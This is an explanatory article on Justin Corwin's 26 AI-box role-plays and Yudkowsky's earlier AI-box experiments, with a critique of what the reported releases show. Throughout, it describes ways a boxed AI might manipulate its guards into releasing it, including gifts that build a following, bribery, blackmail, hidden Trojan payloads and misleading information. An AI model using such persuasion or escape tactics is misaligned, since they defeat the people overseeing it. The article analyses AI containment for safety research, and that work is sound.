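# Justin Corwin's AI-box role-plays on the SL4 mailing list

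## What was the AI-box experiment that Corwin took as his model?

An AI box is a sealed computer system that lets the AI inside affect the outside world only through a narrow channel to its human keepers, usually text. Its purpose is to let people study a very capable AI before trusting it. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), played a boxed AI in two text conversations and both times persuaded the person guarding the box to let the AI out. Justin Corwin, who posted on the same mailing list as Yudkowsky, later staged 26 looser games.

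The list was SL4, short for "Shock Level Four". Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000 and lists its subjects as transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risks. An early subscriber recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky thought most people could not reason coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already knew. He split SL4 off from an older list, Extropians, to discuss the most shocking material, and whether human-level AI would be dangerous by default became one of its main topics. When Yudkowsky invited outsiders to the list's first online chat in February 2002, he described SL4 as a moderated "topic focus" list that preferred advanced subjects to going over the basics again.

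### The argument over boxes

If nobody can tell in advance whether a new AI is safe, its makers can run it in a box, a machine with no outside connections, then question it and open the box once they are satisfied. Brian Atkins (1998) sketched an early version of this idea in an email discussion of AI morality. He imagined a corporation that builds an AI to beat its rivals and keeps it in a physically secure room, cut off from the internet, with very strict procedures for the staff who deal with it. He thought this should contain the AI, barring wild discoveries in physics.

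Atkins was answering Billy Brown (1998), who earlier that day had listed six reasons why confining an AI wouldn't work. Three were technical: no one had ever made human-written software perfectly secure, a superintelligence would need faster machines running more complex programs, and it would be a better programmer than its jailers. The other three were about people. Somebody has to talk to the AI to find out what it is like, and it can then persuade or bribe that person, or give away valuable programs that contain seeds of itself. It could also argue in court that it is a person held in slavery, or win over reporters. Brown said he was only human and had thought of all this in 15 minutes, and he asked what something with an IQ of 1,000 would think of. Yudkowsky's game later relied on the same inference from what a human can do to what a far smarter mind could do.

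Others thought the public was the weak point. In October 2000 James Rogers proposed hard limits on an AI's resources until its makers had contingency plans in place. Dan Fabulich (2000) replied that the AI could simply convince people to let it out, especially if its arguments reached a wider audience. He doubted that a liberal democracy would keep an AI locked up permanently while it begged for a little monitored access, "just a web browser". Its owners could cut off all communication, but he said the AI would then be no more useful to them than a "giant space heater".

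Carl Feynman developed this idea further on SL4 on 15 June 2001, in a thread called "Effective(?) AI Jail". Jimmy Wales, the co-founder of Wikipedia, had imagined visiting the boxed superintelligence for 30 minutes, without a key to the box, and threatening to fire 11 rounds into its processor. Feynman granted that an AI is easy to keep in a box if nobody ever means to let it out. But he said a useful jail also needs a way to release the prisoner, so somebody has to decide when to use it.

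He then told a story in which everyone is suspicious and the AI still gets out. The first visitor leaves the box with stock tips that make him a billionaire. The second gets advice that saves her marriage, the third a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics), the fourth spiritual insights that start a mass movement, and the fifth the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia. The AI never asks for its freedom and is always very nice. Then the visitors come back. The billionaire offers five billion dollars if the AI can run a mutual fund. The happy wife wants it to counsel other couples by telephone, and the mathematician wants to correspond with it. The guru's followers hold a vigil on the lawn. The pharmacologist asks for a brain scanner, a chemistry lab and patients. Even if the person in charge refuses them all, there is still the board of directors, the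 government, and the system administrator who has walked off with a backup tape.

By the end, the AI controls billions of dollars and has thousands of trusting friends and an organized following. Feynman wrote that this is fine if the AI stays nice, but that nobody can do anything about it if it doesn't. He concluded that its makers should build it to be "Friendly" from the start, Yudkowsky's word for reliably benevolent towards humans, instead of counting on a jail. He believed that a superintelligence could control people's minds, but he deliberately left this out because some readers disagreed and the argument was stronger without it.

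This is a story and not evidence, and a stubborn enough institution could presumably turn down the mutual fund and ignore the vigil. But it does identify a pressure that better locks would not relieve, because the people outside want what the AI can give them. The scenario also requires time, a crowd and a series of real gifts, whereas Yudkowsky was defending the more startling claim that one conversation with one guard would be enough.

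### How the game worked

Yudkowsky (2002) set out the dispute on 6 July in *AI-Box Experiments*, as a dialogue between two unnamed people. The first wants to keep the AI in sealed hardware, able to communicate only with its original programmers through a single channel, until they are convinced it is safe. The second replies that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI, one well beyond human ability, would make its keepers want to let it out. The second person argues that a mind faster and smarter than ours "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". The first answers that whatever the AI came up with, "I can always just say no", so the second proposes a test.

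Two people talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours. The AI player plays the boxed AI and tries to get out. The gatekeeper can let it out, but may resolve not to, as firmly and as far in advance as they like. If the gatekeeper still refuses at the end, the AI player pays the gatekeeper a stake, which Yudkowsky called the handicap and which is the only money in the game.

The two-hour requirement applies only to the gatekeeper. Yudkowsky explained on 8 July that the gatekeeper has to listen for that long, and that the AI player may continue for as long as the gatekeeper can be talked into staying.

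The fuller protocol that Yudkowsky published rules out some easy ways of winning. The AI player may not offer the gatekeeper anything in the real world, such as a payment after the game, though the AI character may promise anything. The gatekeeper has to stay in the conversation but can resist by any means, including flat refusal and stepping out of character. A release counts only if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets the AI out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count, and neither does a smaller concession that a real AI could exploit, such as accepting the blueprint for a powerful machine.

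Michael Wiik replied the next day, calling the whole thing ridiculous. He asked what would happen if the AI player lied, starting with the promise to follow the protocol. Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper has the final say on what breaks the rules, and that the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper sends an email saying "I let the AI out". An AI player could therefore cheat only with the gatekeeper's consent, and getting that consent "shows something in itself". This seems a sound safeguard against false reports of victory, unless both players collude, but it gives outsiders no way to judge how the gatekeeper came to agree.

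Outsiders cannot read the conversations, because the players may reveal only the outcome. When a reader asked to see them, Yudkowsky refused because he did not want everyone reading the transcript and deciding that they personally would have held out. As long as believers in boxing did not know what had happened to the gatekeeper, he wrote, "they'll have a harder time logicking themselves into believing it wouldn't happen to them." He added, apparently as a joke, that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password" (a root password gives full control of a computer).

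This is a fair point, since a published transcript shows only one line of attack on one person, and a reader who could resist it may still give in to another. But under the rule, readers are expected to revise their confidence based on a result whose cause they can't examine, and many later objected.

### The two games of 2002

Yudkowsky had already played twice when he posted this, and both gatekeepers had let the AI out. Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March 2002, for $10, and David McFadzean was the gatekeeper in July, for $20.

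According to Yudkowsky, the only rules agreed before his two games with Russell and McFadzean were secrecy and the two-hour minimum. He wrote the detailed protocol after the second game, as a guide for future tests. Its ban on real-world offers and its definition of a voluntary release therefore describe how he thought the game should go, but Russell and McFadzean are not known to have agreed to them. Yudkowsky has since said that he did not bribe the other player or otherwise violate the spirit of the experiment.

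That assurance comes from Yudkowsky (2008), in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, where he also recalled what each man had said before playing. The first found it hard to imagine any combination of words that could make him go against something he had strongly resolved to believe. The second knew by then that someone had let the AI out, but said that this "doesn't constitute a proof" and that he was still convinced nothing would work on him. Yudkowsky asked whether a transhuman AI could persuade him. After some serious thought, the man said he couldn't imagine anything even a transhuman AI could say that would do it, so they had a bet. Yudkowsky was recalling this six years later, but the exchange broadly matches the dialogue he posted in 2002.

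McFadzean took longer to persuade than the two-hour minimum. When Hal Finney congratulated Yudkowsky on changing people's minds in just two hours, Yudkowsky replied that the game had run into overtime, "around four hours total, I think". McFadzean therefore kept talking for about two hours after he was free to leave with his $20. Nobody outside the conversation knows why. He may have been enjoying himself, or he may already have been starting to find the argument persuasive.

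Yudkowsky's only hint about his method was that there was no super-clever trick and that he "just did it the hard way". Some readers guessed that the AI had threatened to destroy the world once it got out, or had promised the gatekeeper a trillion dollars, but Yudkowsky thought a gatekeeper would just keep saying no to offers like these. A commenter on the Something Awful forums could not see how anyone could lose when a gatekeeper could earn $10 by typing "No" every few minutes while reading other web pages. The later protocol forbids such inattention, but it still allows a gatekeeper to read every line and type "No" anyway.

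### What a release was meant to prove

Yudkowsky told Wiik that various people had been saying they would build an AI and not let it out until it convinced them it was Friendly. When he objected that the AI could hack the humans around it, they said they couldn't imagine anything it might say that would convince them against their will. He said the point of the game was "to show that they are wrong."

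The experiment looks for a counterexample. Someone who says that no words could persuade them is making a claim about every conversation they could ever have, and one conversation that does persuade them refutes it. The AI player doesn't have to win often. He also doesn't have to be anything like a superintelligence, because he is standing in for a mind assumed to be much more persuasive than he is. If a human can persuade someone over text in an evening, a transhuman AI should be able to do it more easily, as Finney inferred.

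By the same reasoning, a loss would have been much weaker evidence, since a human might fail where a superintelligence would succeed. Yudkowsky conceded more to the other side, writing that if the AI player had turned out to have no chance of winning, "that would have been a ..."

Colin Hales had suggested that an AI able to understand its jailer well enough to argue its way out would never be in the box to begin with. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but expected people to fall back on a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory, or on training the AI with outside exposure and confining it afterwards. He thought none of this would matter if one could clearly demonstrate that humans cannot keep the AI in.

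Two games give little support for "clearly demonstrate", and Yudkowsky himself classed such results as anecdotal evidence. McFadzean's remark about proof was also correct. Russell's release of the AI showed that he had been wrong about himself, but the next confident person could always claim to be different. McFadzean said this himself and then let the AI out, which makes the excuse less convincing but doesn't rule it out for everybody else.

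Finney (2002) also questioned how committed the two men had been. They had said they were firm, but he asked what they thought would happen if they gave in, and why they wanted to keep the AI in the box at all. He proposed that third parties question the gatekeeper in public before the game and supply reasons for refusing, so that readers could see how strong the gatekeeper's conviction was before the gatekeeper gave in. Yudkowsky called this "a very interesting point" and said he would suggest it next time.

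In the same discussion, Anders Sandberg wanted to turn the game into a role-playing scenario, with a setting that gave the players a motive to keep the AI in, and perhaps a committee of gatekeepers meeting face to face. He thought he might try it with his gaming group. Yudkowsky warned him that this would be a different exercise. He said a role-play should give both sides a fair chance of winning, and should probably let the AI escape by planting a Trojan horse, a gift with a hidden way out. The experiment did not have to be fair to the AI player in this way. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be interested in the results of any role-playing, as long as whoever reported them said that it was role-playing.

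## What did Corwin report, and how did his role-plays differ from Yudkowsky's?

Corwin told SL4 about his games in a post titled "AI Boxing", message 4935 in the archive's folder for July 2002, the month Yudkowsky played McFadzean and announced his first two results. A search did not turn up the post itself, so this account of its contents comes from LessWrong's *AI Boxing*, an encyclopedia-style entry on a discussion site about rationality and AI.

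According to the entry, Corwin played 26 games with no time limit and approached the subjects himself. The AI Alignment Forum, a sister site, also lists "26 trials", but its entry has the same text, so this doesn't confirm the number independently.

It is less clear how often Corwin's gatekeepers released him. LessWrong's entry says that Yudkowsky and Corwin have both talked their way out "on many - but not all - occasions", but it gives no separate figure for Corwin, so his release rate can't be calculated from it. The more natural reading is that each man won often and sometimes lost, which would mean that some of Corwin's gatekeepers held out. But Yudkowsky lost two of his own games, so "not all" would be true of the two men together even if every one of Corwin's gatekeepers gave in.

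Byzantine Laser's thread *The AI Box Experiment*, on the forum of the science-fiction role-playing game Eclipse Phase, also refers to the post. A user called Arenamontanus linked to message 4935 as a "sequel involving some other guy" and took it to show that "somebody else also succeeded", but gave no numbers for Corwin's games either.

The dates of Corwin's games are also unclear. If he began only after Yudkowsky's announcement of 6 July, he had at most 26 days before the month ended and would have had to play about one game a day. If he began after Yudkowsky's first game in March, one or two games a week would have been enough. The slower pace seems more likely for games without a time limit, but this is a guess.

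On 19 May 2002, before he posted about boxing, Corwin asked SL4 what sort of environment a developing AI should live in (Corwin 2002, *AI in &lt;what?&gt;*). He favoured a virtual or sandboxed one, slightly less detailed than our own world. He thought a rich environment would train the AI to handle input, help it develop mental skills and keep its mind close enough to ours for us to relate to it. He also wanted the AI to be effective once it began acting in the real world. He didn't discuss guards or escape, and the email doesn't show whether he expected boxing to work.

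### The two series side by side

Yudkowsky played five games. After his games against Russell and McFadzean, he played three more against people who offered up to $5,000 and won one, according to his own account quoted in the wiki article *AI-box experiment*. The table compares his five games with Corwin's 26.

| | Yudkowsky's experiments | Corwin's role-plays |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 5 | 26 |
| Releases | 3 | Unknown |
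| Recruitment | Gatekeepers approached him | He approached the gatekeepers |
| Prior commitment | The first two gatekeepers said that nothing would persuade them | Unknown |
| Time | Gatekeeper had to stay at least two hours; no maximum | No time limit; unknown whether there was a minimum |
| Stake | $10 and $20 in the first two games; offers of up to $5,000 in the later three | Unknown |
| Secrecy | Conversations kept secret | Unknown |
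| Record | Named gatekeepers and several list messages for the first two games | Corwin's SL4 post; unknown whether any gatekeeper confirmed a result |

The clearest difference is recruitment. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers came forward to show that they couldn't be persuaded, while Corwin approached people himself. Volunteers of that kind have their pride at stake, which should make them harder to persuade. They have probably also read a good deal about superintelligence, so they take the premise seriously and will follow a long argument about it. The people Corwin approached may have had neither the pride nor the background. On balance, his way of recruiting probably raised the odds that the AI would be released, although a bored acquaintance who finds the premise silly can also be quite hard to persuade.

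Corwin also chose whom to ask. Even if he didn't pick people who seemed easy to persuade, people who agree to play are probably more open to argument than people who decline. It is unknown how many declined, or whether the 26 games had 26 different gatekeepers. Someone who had already let the AI out might be more willing to do it again, or less willing if they regretted it.

The gatekeepers' prior beliefs matter more than who contacted whom. If Corwin asked each of them for a declaration like Russell's or McFadzean's, his series would be a much larger version of Yudkowsky's. If he only asked people whether they wanted to play, they had no public position to abandon and little to lose by giving in. Finney's proposal to question gatekeepers in public before the game would have been just as useful for Corwin's games.

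A monetary stake gives the gatekeeper another reason to refuse. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, a paper on how to test powerful AI systems safely, note that Yudkowsky's gatekeepers let him out "despite a monetary incentive not to do so". Both gatekeepers in the small-stake games let him out, but two of the three refused when the stakes reached thousands of dollars. Larger stakes may make gatekeepers more likely to refuse, but five games can't establish this. If his three wins had been distributed at random among the five games, there would have been a 30% chance that they included both small-stake games.

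If Corwin's gatekeepers had no money at stake, a tired one could have ended the game by agreeing to let the AI out and lost nothing. Presumably he could also have just left.

### What "no time limit" does

Neither Yudkowsky's games nor Corwin's had an upper time limit. LessWrong's entry contrasts Yudkowsky's requirement of "at least two hours" with Corwin's lack of a time limit, which makes the two designs sound more different than they were.

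Corwin's role-plays may have differed in having no minimum length. A gatekeeper who could leave after five minutes could win easily, which would lower the odds of release. But if "no time limit" meant that Corwin could continue for as long as the gatekeeper would listen, perhaps over several sittings, release would be more likely.

Suppose a gatekeeper has a 10% chance of giving in during each hour of conversation. The chance that he has given in by the end of hour *n* is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 19% after two hours, 34% after four and 65% after ten. A real gatekeeper who has refused for nine hours is probably more stubborn than average and less likely to give in during the tenth, so extra time would help the AI player less than the formula suggests, but it would still help.

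A game without a time limit is also hard to score. In LessWrong's general description of the game, the gatekeeper wins if the AI is still in the box "after a certain period of time". Without such a period, there is no set point at which he wins, and the game ends when he gives in, he leaves, or the AI player gives up. An AI player who keeps going in the doubtful cases will finish with more releases than one who stops at a fixed time, even if both are equally persuasive and report honestly. Corwin's total would also depend on whether he recorded a loss when a game petered out, or counted that game at all.

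### Practice, secrecy and the record

Playing more games probably helped Corwin. By the last one he had tried to talk his way out 25 times, and the other player may never have played before. Yudkowsky had played only four games before his last. Practice evidently doesn't guarantee a win, though, because Yudkowsky lost his last two games.

The benefit of practice depends partly on secrecy. If Corwin's gatekeepers were free to talk about their games, later gatekeepers could have heard what to expect and prepared for it. If they had promised silence, as Yudkowsky's had, only Corwin learned from one game to the next.

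Secrecy probably makes a release more likely for another reason. A gatekeeper who expects his friends to read the transcript has a reason not to give in to a weak argument, and both players will be more careful about anything personal. Arenamontanus, who wanted someone to repeat the experiment properly and without the secrecy, suggested with a smiley that transcripts could be redacted "if the AI starts using too sensitive blackmail". It is unclear from LessWrong's entry whether Corwin published any of his transcripts.

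Some readers doubted that the games had taken place. In the same Eclipse Phase thread, a user called gambler1650, who said he was a scientist, pointed out that the players' word proves nothing. They could have agreed to pretend, or even be one person with two accounts. Arenamontanus answered that he knew some of the people involved and found them very sincere, but he agreed that the experiment needed a proper write-up before academics could cite it as more than an anecdote.

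Yudkowsky's first two games can be partly checked, because his announcement named both gatekeepers and linked to four SL4 messages about the game with Russell and three about the game with McFadzean. The only source that later pages cite for Corwin's 26 games is his own post. Nothing suggests that he made any of it up. The main worry is that even an honest AI player can be generous about what counts as a release. If Corwin judged this himself instead of leaving it to the gatekeeper, or counted a gatekeeper who allowed the AI one supervised look at the internet, his total could be higher than it would have been under Yudkowsky's rules.

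### Role-play and experiment

The table also leaves out what the gatekeepers thought they were doing. On 8 July 2002, Yudkowsky asked Sandberg on the Extropians list to label any role-play as one, because "the dynamics of roleplaying are different from the dynamics of the experiment". Nothing connects this remark with Corwin.

He expected a role-play to be fair, but not the experiment. He wrote in his rules, which *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* quotes, that the players are not trying to play a fair game. A gatekeeper can win the experiment by saying no for two hours without giving a reason, but doing this in a role-play spoils the game for everyone. A considerate player will therefore give the AI some kind of opening, which raises the odds of release before anyone has made a good argument.

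Sandberg replied the next day. He agreed about labelling, since good scientific reporting has to describe its methods, but disagreed about fairness. He wrote that a good session with experienced players has "no need for winners and losers", and that one of his own players was more like a second gamemaster (the person who runs the story). If Sandberg is right, a role-play is even further from the experiment than Yudkowsky thought. A player who is helping to write a story may open the box because that makes a better story, so the release is weak evidence that he found the AI convincing.

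Sandberg had also worried that his group would make the test "too easy". In their previous session, they had accepted a proposal from a posthuman (a being with abilities far beyond a human's) that had a bad reputation.

Role-playing can also favour the gatekeeper. A player immersed in the role of a conscientious guard, in a fictional world where the last escaped AI did terrible damage, might well hold out longer than someone with $10 at stake.

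It isn't clear which side of this line Corwin's games fall on. The labels don't help much, since LessWrong's entry calls his games "experiments" while the wiki article *AI-box experiment* calls Yudkowsky's own version a "roleplaying exercise". A better test is whether a gatekeeper could refuse as himself, without needing a reason inside the story, and consider that a legitimate win. Yudkowsky's protocol guarantees this. Corwin may have told his gatekeepers the same thing, or he may have expected them to play along.

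Corwin's games were not strict replications of Yudkowsky's, because Corwin changed how the gatekeepers came to play and may have changed much else. Babcock and colleagues write that others "replicated" Yudkowsky's result, but they don't name Corwin in that passage. Corwin's games did have a different person playing the AI. Arenamontanus thought this was the important part, because Yudkowsky is "pretty hard to beat in a discussion (even when he is wrong :-) )", and his two early wins might have shown only how hard he is to beat.

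## What were the releases taken to show, and does it follow?

Arenamontanus drew a fairly modest conclusion from Corwin's post, writing in Byzantine Laser's thread that a second person's success "reinforces the conclusion" that a persuasive AI is hard to keep locked up. He stressed that he meant a human-level AI. He granted that critics could call the setup biased or say that the games don't test anything important, but he still thought the games were a good reason not to be overconfident about controlling smart systems.

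LessWrong's entry on boxing puts the same games next to a bolder claim, that a box is unlikely to hold an artificial general intelligence (an AI with broad, human-like abilities) in the long term. The reason given is that the AI might be a superintelligence and could talk its keeper into freeing it. The entry then gives one joint result for Yudkowsky and Corwin and contrasts how they ran their games. The AI Alignment Forum's copy also lists their games together. Neither site adds them up, but a reader easily might, and would get 31 games, 26 of them Corwin's. Most of the apparent evidence would then come from the less well documented series.

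People could use the releases to support three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a human can talk some people into opening the box. A stronger one is that a human can talk most people into it. The strongest is that no human guard could contain an AI far more capable than any human.

### Some people open the box

A single genuine release is enough to support the weakest claim, even if Corwin counted releases generously and some of his gatekeepers were just tired. For this claim, it doesn't matter how he found his gatekeepers, how long he talked to them or how many refused. His series is therefore useful to anyone who suspects that something odd happened in the games with Russell and McFadzean, because it could support the claim without them.

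But the claim is not very surprising. King Shere, another user in the Eclipse Phase thread, pointed out that unreformed criminals can convince people to release them, though he based this on media portrayals of parole boards. Yudkowsky's first two results were surprising because both gatekeepers had said that nothing would persuade them. If Corwin's gatekeepers didn't say this, his releases show only that people can be persuaded if they haven't ruled it out, which few would have denied.

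Some people would need little persuading to open the box. A user called Saerain admitted to being "a very poor candidate" for the game, having always thought it extremely unlikely that a superintelligence would turn out malicious. If someone with that view opened the box, it would be weak evidence that the AI player was persuasive.

Corwin's success makes it less likely that Yudkowsky won only through a rare gift, but it doesn't show that the gift is common. Both men posted on the same mailing list and chose to try, and someone who tried and failed had little reason to write about it.

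### Why 26 games give no rate

"Most people" is a claim about a proportion, so testing it requires the number of releases, which is missing for Corwin. Even if he had picked his 26 gatekeepers at random from the general population and played each of them once, he would need at least 18 releases to show, by the usual 5% standard, that most people would give in to him. If exactly half of all people would give in, he would still get 17 or more releases in about 8% of such series, and 18 or more in about 4%. LessWrong's phrase "many - but not all" could describe either 18 releases or ten.

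Even 20 releases, an observed rate of 77%, would leave the true rate quite uncertain. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates compatible with the result) would run from about 58% to 89%.

Corwin didn't pick people at random, though, and only those who agreed to play could produce a result. Say he asked 52 people, half of them agreed, and 18 of those let him out. The share of the 52 he could have persuaded would then be anywhere from 35% (18 people), if none of those who declined would have let him out, to 85% (44 people), if all of them would have. Playing the same willing people again wouldn't narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from those who never played. The 52 would also be limited to people Corwin could reach in 2002, who were probably more interested in computers than most.

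The calculation also assumes that the games were independent. That assumption fails if the gatekeepers discussed the games with each other, Corwin got better with practice, or some people played more than once. If 13 people had each played twice and done the same thing both times, the 26 games would provide no more information about people in general than 13 games.

Corwin played the AI in all 26 games, so a release rate would describe how people respond to him, and he may be unusually good or bad at persuading them. Another hundred games with him as the AI would measure his release rate more precisely, but not anyone else's.

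If the claim is that an ordinary person could talk most people into opening the box, Corwin's series is a sample of one persuader. If the claim is only that at least one human could do it, one very good persuader is enough, but the gatekeepers must still be a fair sample. The second claim is closer to what worries people about AI, since a very capable AI would presumably argue at least as well as the best human.

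The general public may not be the right population to test, since a laboratory would choose its guards. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, an online essay, compares a boxed AI to Tolkien's Ring, which tempts whoever carries it. Hobbits resist it better than the Wise do, because they want little and take a duty seriously once they accept it. The essay concludes that AI safety researchers make poor guards and that prison guards or spies might do better, because the researchers have thought a lot about strange scenarios and are unusually willing to change their minds when they hear an argument.

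In the Eclipse Phase thread, a user called remade similarly guessed that the AI would fail to persuade very honest people who had promised not to open the box and people satisfied with life as it is. These are only guesses, and one of them comes from a novel. But if they are even partly right, the release rate among people who agreed to play against Corwin could be much too high for well-chosen guards. A laboratory would still have to identify people who would hold firm, and it couldn't rely on asking them, because Russell and McFadzean were also sure of themselves before they let the AI out.

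### From a human persuader to a superhuman one

Corwin's releases can't establish that no human guard could hold a far more capable AI, because nobody in the games was superhuman. The claim doesn't depend on a release rate. If Corwin had lost 25 of his 26 games, a believer could still reasonably say that a superintelligence would have won them.

If Corwin talked a particular gatekeeper into opening the box, an AI that could do everything he did and more could presumably persuade the same gatekeeper. This argument doesn't cover the gatekeepers who held out. For them, one also has to assume that some series of messages would make each of them open the box, and that the AI could find it before the gatekeeper stopped listening. Either assumption could be wrong. Some gatekeepers may be too stubborn for any text to persuade, and finding the right words for others may require knowing far more about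 them than the AI could learn from a chat.

Byzantine Laser wanted a list of the tactics that won the games, as a starting point for preventing them. Arenamontanus replied that such a list would contain only tactics that unaugmented humans can think of. Preparing against those would be a bit like chimps building a trap for humans by making sure that no chimp could find the way out. He added that humans and chimps share some limitations, which makes an escape at least a little harder.

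The analogy between humans and chimps is a good answer to anyone who would feel safe after studying Corwin's tricks. It is weaker as evidence about persuasion, because humans control chimps with tools, cages and planning, and hardly ever by persuading them. A large advantage in intelligence might work mainly through means other than conversation.

Babcock and colleagues draw a more careful conclusion from Yudkowsky's result and its replications, which is that past some level of intelligence, nobody should let an untrusted AI hold two-way conversations, and that at a higher level even its log files need great care. This is a precaution, so a serious possibility that the guard will fail is enough to justify it. They also discuss avoiding the problem by letting the AI answer only a small number of multiple-choice questions. They consider this effective, but expect it to make the AI much less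 useful and harder to study. If they are right, a box might still work even if no guard could resist persuasion in an open conversation.

### Whether the releases were real

gambler1650, who doubted that the games had taken place, had two further reasons for suspicion. A person who had shown that an AI could talk its way out, and who was worried about it, ought to want everyone to know how. He also found it hard to believe that no gatekeeper had ever let anything slip. A user called nick012000 proposed that somebody should beat Yudkowsky as gatekeeper, hand back the winnings and post the log in breach of the promise. He added that, having said so in public, he could no longer be the one to do it.

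The secrecy rule, whatever its merits, doesn't help anyone check a result. Arenamontanus could offer only his own word that the players were sincere, and he told gambler1650 that this meant having to judge Arenamontanus's credibility as well. Yudkowsky was the only player Arenamontanus vouched for by name.

Neither series was independently checked. This is a bigger problem for Corwin's, and it casts doubt on even the weakest claim. A result could mislead even if no player lied, because a gatekeeper who thought people should take AI risk more seriously might have opened the box partly because a release would be good publicity.

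### Little to lose

Russell and McFadzean each lost $20 or less by opening the box, and perhaps some pride. A real guard might lose a career or face prosecution, in addition to the consequences of whatever the AI did next. A commenter on the Lord of the Rings essay noted that the game can remove even the imagined threat of punishment, because the AI player makes up the AI's backstory. He can announce that the gatekeeper won't face arrest, and the gatekeeper has to play as though this were true.

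On the other hand, a real AI could offer much more. A gatekeeper who is promised a cure for cancer in the game knows that no cure exists, but a real guard with an ill child might be offered one that works. The game therefore weakens both the fear and the temptation, and it isn't clear which matters more. Yudkowsky did worse at higher stakes, which hints that the fear has some effect. The problem affects his first two games and probably Corwin's too, unless Corwin's gatekeepers had something at stake that later accounts don't mention.

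Finney had this weakness in mind when he asked what repercussions the gatekeepers had imagined. He proposed questioning them publicly beforehand, which would have left the secrecy rule intact because the game itself would stay private. Yudkowsky welcomed the idea, and his later experience suggests it was needed. *AI-box experiment* quotes him recalling that the people who offered him thousands of dollars didn't seem sincerely convinced that even a transhuman AI would fail to persuade them, and that he thought they were "just curious".

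For Corwin's games, public questioning beforehand would have shown whether the gatekeepers had any firm view to give up. It would also have changed who played, because fewer people are willing to face strangers' questions than to chat, and those who are willing are probably more stubborn. This would help anyone looking for a counterexample, who wants the firmest gatekeeper available, but would make it harder to estimate how most people would behave.

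### Spoiling the game

A gatekeeper may also open the box because refusing seems unsporting. One commenter on the Lord of the Rings essay compared stepping out of character to a naive chess player grabbing the opponent's king and claiming victory. The commenters disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's rules let a gatekeeper ignore everything and type "no" each time, and one thought the rules were contradictory.

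Gatekeepers who have read Yudkowsky's protocol know that it allows them to be spoilsports, but Russell and McFadzean played before it existed and may not have felt free to do so. The problem is probably worse for Corwin if his gatekeepers thought they were joining a role-play and wanted to give the AI a sporting chance, as Yudkowsky expected role-players to do.

Real guards can also be too polite, and confidence tricksters exploit this. But much of the politeness in a game is towards a fellow player who has given up an evening to play, and a real AI couldn't count on that kind of politeness.

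### Yampolskiy's criticism

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, called Yudkowsky's experiments "unscientific and explicitly designed to show impossibility of confinement". His paper *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012) proposes a protocol for a more secure box, which might delay harm from a superintelligence while letting humanity benefit from it.

Yudkowsky could accept half of this. He had said openly that he wanted to show that believers in boxing were wrong, which is not a flaw when the goal is to produce a counterexample. Someone who wants to show that a lock can be picked should try as hard as possible to pick it. But the design would be a poor way to estimate how often guards fail, and no version of the game with a human playing the AI could show that confinement is impossible.

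Yampolskiy's criticism is about Yudkowsky's protocol, but Corwin's looser games were hardly more scientific.

Four years later, Yampolskiy was one of Babcock's co-authors on the paper that describes Yudkowsky's result as replicated and bases a warning on it. The two positions are compatible, since an unscientific demonstration can still justify some caution. But the later paper covers the replications in half a sentence, citing two sources without naming any player in the text. It doesn't say how the gatekeepers were recruited or how often they gave in, so it is poor evidence that researchers on confinement had examined Corwin's games.

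### Why prisoners stay in prison

A colleague of Arenamontanus suggested real prisoners as "a nice counterexample to the boxing experiment". Presumably many of them argue for their release, yet very few get out this way. The Lord of the Rings essay makes the same point by imagining Yudkowsky in prison. If he can talk his way out of a box about half the time, he should have a decent chance with a prison guard, but the essay calls it highly doubtful that he could do this in a few hours. It concludes that the gatekeepers in these games were not the strongest opponents for the AI.

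One commenter thought the comparison unfair because a guard who simply lets a prisoner go will almost certainly be punished, and the prisoner, who then has to hide for life, usually has little to offer in return. A boxed superintelligence could offer a great deal. Another commenter replied that someone who freed an AI might also face arrest and a hostile press, which the game leaves out.

Arenamontanus had a different explanation. A prisoner has to defeat a system, while the AI player has to persuade only one person. The system can punish disloyal jailers, check their decisions and make sure its rules work. Byzantine Laser added that a prisoner who wins over the guard on his cell block still has to get past a guard at the front door, who has less interest in helping him. He suggested giving control of the AI's outside connections to people who have little or no contact with it. A user called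 Decivre made the same point using the example of psychologists, who talk to prisoners all the time but don't get the keys to their cells.

Whether extra guards make the box more secure depends on how many of them must agree to open it. Suppose each of three guards has a 50% chance of giving in, independently of the others. If all three must agree, the AI gets out 12.5% of the time. If any one of them can open the box alone, it gets out 87.5% of the time, which is worse than with a single guard. The 12.5% figure rises towards 50% if an argument that convinces one guard tends to convince the others, or if the first guard to be convinced helps persuade the rest.

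Arenamontanus didn't think organisation would solve everything, since badly organised groups can be very stupid and building smart ones is "a black art we do not yet understand". He also pointed out that an AI may not need anyone to open the box. It could get someone to run a program on an internet-connected computer, or to follow advice that looks innocuous. This resembles Feynman's story, in which the AI gains power through gifts.

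King Shere half-remembered a similar puzzle. A guard has no clock and must free a prisoner at a set time, so the prisoner supplies a clock that runs slightly wrong. The guard inspects it, finds no fault and opens the door a few seconds early, believing he has followed the rules. Giving the keys to someone outside the conversation wouldn't help if that person relied on information from the prisoner.

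The comparison with prisons applies equally to Yudkowsky's and Corwin's games, if Corwin also played against one person at a time. It weakens the inference from one gatekeeper's failure to a whole institution's, but not the claim that some people can be persuaded. However, prisoners are on average no cleverer than their guards, so the record of prisons is weak evidence about a far more capable inmate. Arenamontanus thought that we may be unable to prove any security against a superintelligence, and would then never know whether we were being paranoid, prudent or just wasting effort. But he proposed a version of the game that would test part of this, in which the AI has to persuade a group.

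## Did later games and experiments give the same answer?

Yudkowsky's own later games had mixed results. He played three opponents for thousands of dollars, after checking that they could afford to lose the money. Carl Shulman let him out, but then Russell Wallace and D. Alex refused, and Yudkowsky stopped playing. He later wrote that losing had wrecked him for that day and the next, and that he hadn't liked the person he turned into when he started to lose.

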